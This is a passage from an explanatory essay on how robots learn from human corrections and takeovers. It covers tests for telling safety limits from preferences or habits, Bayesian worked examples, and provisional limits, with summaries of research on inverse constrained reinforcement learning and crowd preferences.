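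*Improving While Deployed* (2026), which uses takeovers from real roads, warns that copying them directly may reinforce delayed reactions. Its method creates extra versions of each recorded correction that begin half a second earlier, a second earlier and so on. In the corridor, the half-second shift would change the recorded 0.5 metres to the intended 1.0, but the one-second shift would give 1.5, so engineers would still need to know roughly how late the operator was.

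### When a rough model is good enough

Every model of a person is rough, but many robots still learn useful things from corrections. Experiments by Hong and colleagues support this, as do those by Wang and Fitzgerald, who inferred task goals from real corrections without assuming that the corrections were optimal.

Whether a rough model is good enough depends partly on how precise the answer must be. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* found that the timing of a correction helped a robot infer the person's goal early, but was of limited help in learning precise constraints. A rough model of when people step in may be enough to tell which hole a shape belongs in, but not how many centimetres of clearance someone insists on.

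The robot must also work under conditions like those in the data. In the corridor, a w of 2 produces the right behaviour as long as k stays below 2. Hong and colleagues warn that a new environment can amplify small errors in a learned reward. Skalse and Abate distinguish between inferring a reward to imitate a person's behaviour and to find out what the person wants. For imitation, the reward can be wrong as long as it leads to the right behaviour. An engineer who plans to change the robot's speed, route or reward for punctuality needs to know what the operator wants.

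Finally, small errors must have small consequences. If residents like a gap of 1.5 metres and the robot leaves 1.4, hardly anyone will mind. But if the robot brakes 10 centimetres too late, it will hit someone.

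## How to tell a safety limit from other causes

Before working on the last 10 centimetres, an engineer needs to know whether the corrections were protecting a safety limit. The engineer usually can't tell from a log of one robot on one route, however long it is. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that in a fixed environment, under certain conditions, a machine that obeys a constraint behaves exactly like one with a suitable penalty instead.

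A limit on the average amount of some harm is weaker than a boundary nobody may cross, but it is just as hard to tell from a penalty. Suppose two robots each earn a small bonus for acting unpredictably. One may take a risky shortcut on at most 10 percent of its trips, while the other has no limit but loses 3.2 points each time it takes the shortcut. If the shortcut is worth 1 point, both robots take it on 10 percent of trips, so they look identical. If its worth rises to 3 points, the robot with the limit stays at 10 percent and the other takes the shortcut on 45 percent of trips.

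The engineer therefore has to change something and see what happens to the corrections. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) supports this approach by showing that data from at least two experts can reveal a reward, apart from a constant, if the experts pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Two supervisors with different tastes wouldn't meet that condition because they would be pursuing different rewards.

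### Changing one thing at a time

The definitions of the causes suggest six tests.

| What changes | Data needed | What a safety limit predicts | What could fool the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for crossing | The same scene at several bonuses | The boundary stops moving, however large the bonus | The bonuses are too small, or the supervisor fears being blamed |
| Task | The same hazard on different errands | The boundary stays | A habit would stay too |
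| Speed and brakes | Distances at several speeds, with weak and strong brakes | The distance follows the stopping distance | The supervisor doesn't know that the brakes changed |
| Supervisor | Several people watching the same behaviour | Others also step in, though not at exactly the same point | They all learned the same cautious habit |
| Nothing | The same person and scene, several times | The correction returns | Preferences and habits return too |
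| Danger | The same scene with the hazard made harmless | The correction stops | The supervisor doesn't believe that it is harmless |

Bärgman, Smith and Werneke (2015), in *Quantifying drivers’ comfort-zone and dread-zone boundaries*, ran something close to the first test. On a test track, 22 drivers decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming full-sized balloon car moving at 50 km/h. They first drove as they would on an ordinary day, then as if very late for something like a job interview. When hurried, they consistently accepted smaller time gaps, so the gap they had kept before was at least partly a preference.

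The researchers call the smallest gap that hurried drivers accepted the dread-zone boundary, and define it as a limit people won't voluntarily cross even with extra motives. The experiment doesn't establish such a limit, because it tried only one imagined level of hurry, and a driver with more at stake might have accepted a smaller gap. The balloon may also have made people bolder, and everyone drove the hurried runs last, when they had practised. Testing several levels of real reward would be more convincing. If the accepted gap keeps shrinking as the reward grows, it is a preference, but a limit becomes more plausible if the gap stops shrinking well before the reward stops growing.

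Varying only the robot's speed is a weak test, because people also want more room around a faster robot for comfort. Varying its brakes as well makes the test stronger. The table compares the stopping distance with a courtesy gap equal to the distance the robot travels in one second.

| Speed | Stopping distance, brakes of 2 m/s² | Stopping distance, brakes of 4 m/s² | Courtesy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
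| 1 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.125 m | 1 m |
| 2 m/s | 1 m | 0.5 m | 2 m |
| 4 m/s | 4 m | 2 m | 4 m |

At 4 metres per second with the weaker brakes, an operator who fears a collision and one who is being polite would both start braking 4 metres away. With the stronger brakes, the fearful operator can wait until 2 metres, while the polite one has no reason to change. An operator who always reacts late adds a distance that grows in proportion to speed, as the courtesy gap does, so the engineer should look for the safety limit in the part of the distance that grows with the square of speed. She should also let operators drive the robot after its brakes are replaced. Otherwise they may keep braking at 4 metres because they think the robot still needs that distance to stop.

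Wang and Fitzgerald provide some indirect evidence about changing the supervisor. They trained their six models in two ways, one where the same person's corrections could appear in both the training and test data, and one where the test data came only from new people. If personal habits mattered a lot, the models should have done much worse on new people, but they did significantly worse in only 2 of the 12 comparisons across the two tasks. However, all the participants came from one university community and supervised the same arm, so any habit they shared would have carried over to the new people. Only the last test in the table, making the hazard harmless, reliably exposes a cautious habit that every supervisor shares.

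Repeated corrections at the same place can be due to chance. Suppose a driver passes 100 bends three times each and touches the pedal at random on one pass in ten. The chance of three touches at any particular bend is 1 in 1,000, but the chance of three touches at one or more of the 100 bends is about 10 percent. An engineer who searches a long log for repeated corrections should check whether the ones she finds recur on new drives.

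### What one hard stop shows

Engineers often can't run these tests, and have to judge a correction from the log. Bayes' rule shows how much a single clue is worth. Suppose that before looking at how a driver braked, we think the takeover had a 0.25 probability of protecting a safety limit, 0.55 of expressing a preference and 0.20 of having some other cause. Suppose also that drivers brake hard in 60 percent of safety takeovers and in 10 percent of each of the other kinds. These numbers are invented. If the driver braked hard, the probability of safety is

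0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.55 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.225 ≈ 0.67.

The probability that the correction reflects a preference falls to 0.24, and the probability of other causes falls to 0.09. Hard braking multiplies the odds of a safety limit by 6 whatever the prior, so the final probability depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior probability of safety | After hard braking | After gentler braking |
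|---|---|---|
| 6% | 28% | 3% |
| 10% | 40% | 5% |
| 25% | 67% | 13% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% |

The prior in the first row comes from takeovers in situations the Porsche function was designed to handle. It is roughly the share of those takeovers in which the function's sensors had missed or lost a vehicle. With that prior, most hard stops would still not be about safety. An engineer who took the prior from a company's crash reports would conclude from the same pedal data that most of them were.

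The 60 and 10 percent can also vary. *Design of an Estimator Using the Artificial Neural Network Technique* found, with 14 drivers, that the braking signals rose with speed in every type of braking, so "hard" has to mean hard for that speed. *A Simulation-Based Study of the Effect of Brake Light Flashing Frequency* found that at 50 km/h people braked harder when the car ahead slowed at 1 g than at 0.25 g, but there was no significant effect at 80 km/h. If hard braking were equally common for every cause, observing it would leave the initial 0.25 unchanged.

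Drivers also differ in how hard they brake. *Effect of In-Vehicle Audio Warning System on Driver's Speed Control Performance* reports an average maximum deceleration of 5.4 m/s² for the least experienced drivers, 7.2 for those with medium experience and 6.0 for the most experienced. If a driver brakes hard in 40 percent of her non-safety takeovers, the probability that a hard-braking takeover reflects a safety limit drops from 0.67 to 0.33. Seeing her brake hard again at the same bend wouldn't multiply the odds by 6 again, because her habit of braking hard would explain both stops.

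We can add the result of a test in the same way. Suppose we offer the driver a bonus for leaving the car alone, and she takes over again anyway. Let the probability of this be 0.95 if the cause is a safety limit, 0.3 if it is a preference and 0.8 if it is one of the other causes, which include habits. The probability of a safety limit then rises from 0.67 to 0.81, and that of a preference falls from 0.24 to 0.09. The probability of the other causes stays at 0.09, since a bonus does little to rule out a habit.

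### Timing, rewards and crowds

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* applies the same rule to the timing of corrections. Its model, trained on corrections from 120 people, estimates how likely a correction is at each moment for each possible goal. It uses seven features of the arm's motion, such as whether the arm is heading straight for that goal. Suppose the probability that a person stops the arm at a given moment is 0.08 if she wants the blue hole and 0.02 if she wants the red one. If she stops it then, and both goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability that she wants blue rises to 80 percent before she has moved the arm.

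*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* found that timing combined with the place and direction of the first push predicted the goal better than either clue alone, as long as the data excluded corrections in the last tenth of the arm's path. When those corrections were included, the combination did worse than place and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm very near the goal.

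An engineer could adapt this method to infer causes instead of goals, by asking which cause makes a takeover at this moment most likely. But the researchers knew the correct hole in every trial and could train their model on it. Nobody has a comparable record of the true causes of takeovers, so the engineer would first have to run the tests above on at least some takeovers.

Zhang and colleagues' method, published in October 2026, infers a constraint from the rewards an expert passed up, and it needs only safe demonstrations. Its guarantee assumes that the expert is perfect and that the learner knows the reward, how the machine moves and the value of what comes later. Under those assumptions, any alternative that would have earned more must break the constraint at some step, though the proof doesn't show which one. On five simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues report 35 to 97 percent fewer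 forbidden steps than with their main comparison method, which also had access to possibly unsafe data.

This depends heavily on knowing the reward. When the researchers replaced the true reward with one that a neural network had learned, forbidden steps increased on all five robots, for example from 15 to 89 per 1,000 on one and from 18 to 65 on another. Training the network to match the slopes of the true reward reversed part of the increase, but that requires the true reward, which an engineer doesn't have when the supervisors are human. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that inferring rewards and constraints together can make both much more ambiguous.

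*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, from May 2026, avoids this problem by using comparisons from many people who have different goals but share a penalty for unsafe steps. The table gives averages over six simulated environments for the paper's method, which combines learned behaviours, and for two simpler methods. It shows task reward relative to a method that was given the true penalty, and violations relative to a robot that ignored safety.

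| Training | Task reward | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 146% | 100% |
| Task reward and learned reward, equally weighted | 82% | 5% |
| Combining learned behaviours (two versions) | 92–93% | 2–3% |

The comparisons in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* came from programs that all had the same penalty, so the agreement about safety was built in. When the researchers flipped some of the answers at random, violations increased. The paper also acknowledges that there is more than one way to split people's rewards into a personal and a shared part. If every operator likes a gap of 1.5 metres, or has learned to keep close to the left wall, that belongs to the shared part along with avoiding collisions. Using a crowd is in effect the change-of-supervisor test on a large scale, and neither method can distinguish a shared habit from a safety limit.

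### Asking the person

Drivers in the Porsche study recorded voice notes giving reasons for stepping in that the vehicle data couldn't show. But they took over about 36 times an hour. If each explanation lasted ten seconds, they would spend six minutes of every hour explaining themselves, which few customers would put up with for long.

A robot can ask less often if it can identify what it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee and moves the cup past a laptop at varying distances. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy keeping the cup upright to pay attention to it. The paper models her behaviour by multiplying how much she cares about each feature (its weight) by how much attention she paid to it. A weight of 10 with an attention of 0.1 therefore predicts the same behaviour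 as a weight of 1 with full attention, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't distinguish the two.

One robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which the demonstrator did or didn't pursue that feature. If the distance to a laptop varies a lot, for example, the robot says it is uncertain how to handle this distance and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after no guidance or after just watching the robot.

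The method must limit its questions, because a long list of features tires people and makes their answers worse. Merker and colleagues use a language model to pick the features that probably matter, so the robot may never ask about an unusual concern. A question can also create a concern, since someone may start avoiding the laptop only because the robot mentioned it. When a feature hardly varies, the robot doesn't ask about it, although a person can keep a steady distance out of fear, taste or habit.

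People's stated feelings do not reliably predict what they will refuse. Bärgman and colleagues asked drivers to rate the risk of each turn on a 15-point scale. For the last gap drivers accepted, the average rating was 5.1 in the ordinary runs and 7.1 in the hurried ones. Even the hurried rating, at the supposed dread boundary, was slightly below the middle of the scale. Drivers also found the hurried turns less comfortable, but they were not significantly less likely to say they would make the same decision again.

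People are probably most reliable about things they have just experienced. A driver knows she brushed the pedal by accident, and a user knows she changed her mind about the toothpaste. The driver may not know what bonus would make her accept a smaller gap, because nobody has offered her one. It therefore makes sense to ask people about accidents, changed goals and stuck robots, which are hard to identify from the log, and to distinguish limits from preferences by actually changing the reward.

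### A limit for the time being

While the cause is unclear, the robot still has to do something when it next reaches the same place. It could treat the correction as a limit until someone finds out more. The argument for this is that a collision costs far more than a detour. Suppose that ignoring a true limit would soon cause one collision costing 1,000, after which the engineers would know about the limit, and that obeying a false one costs 1 on every trip. If P is the probability that the correction marked a safety limit, a provisional limit is worth keeping for up to

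1,000 × P / (1 − P) trips.

For the hard stop with a P of 0.67, that is about 2,000 trips. With a P of 0.25 it is 333, and with 0.06 it is 64. Even an improbable limit deserves some caution at first, but not forever. The penalty for crossing a limit, set here at 1,000, has to be finite, though one could object that a safety limit by definition allows no trade-offs. If the penalty were infinite, any correction that might conceivably concern safety would restrict the robot permanently, and it would soon have nowhere left to go.

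*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) describes how learning algorithms can be too cautious or too willing to take risks. Some algorithms score a whole run by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe. A run of 100 steps that are each 95 percent safe then scores 0.6 percent, so the robot avoids nearly everything it hasn't seen an expert do. But if the reward for an unfamiliar step is high enough, the robot may take it even with only a 50 percent chance of being safe.

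Their own algorithm looks up the most similar state in the demonstrations and discourages the robot from valuing an uncertain state more highly than that one. The robot can still pass through uncertain states, and it learns to return to familiar ones. This seems a reasonable compromise for unclear corrections too, but it relies on similar states being similarly safe. That fails at the top of a staircase, where a safe position and a dangerous one can be half a metre apart.

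The engineer must also decide how far a provisional limit should reach. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) extends each correction to the states the robot would have reached next. This method assumes that the robot would have carried on in the same way and that the person would have made the same correction in those states. Extending a correction further covers more of the dangerous states but makes wrong labels more likely. For example, if a person stops a robot 2 metres from a wall, the engineer can infer a good deal about the next metre but very little about the room behind the wall.

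The strongest reason against provisional limits is that they keep the robot away from situations where it could gather the evidence needed to remove them. In *Q-OIL*, progress had often stalled before a human took over, and placing a limit wherever that happened would also deprive the robot of the practice it needs.

A provisional limit is easiest to justify when the possible harm is hard to undo and another route takes little extra time or effort. It should have an expiry date and a planned test. In the corridor, the robot could keep its distance for 300 trips. The engineers could then send it past a dummy at walking pace, with the operator's hand on the stop button. If she lets it pass the dummy but stops it for a resident, they have good reason to keep some limit, though she may have stopped it out of politeness. If she also stops it for the dummy, they should make sure she knows it is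 a dummy before concluding that she acted out of habit.
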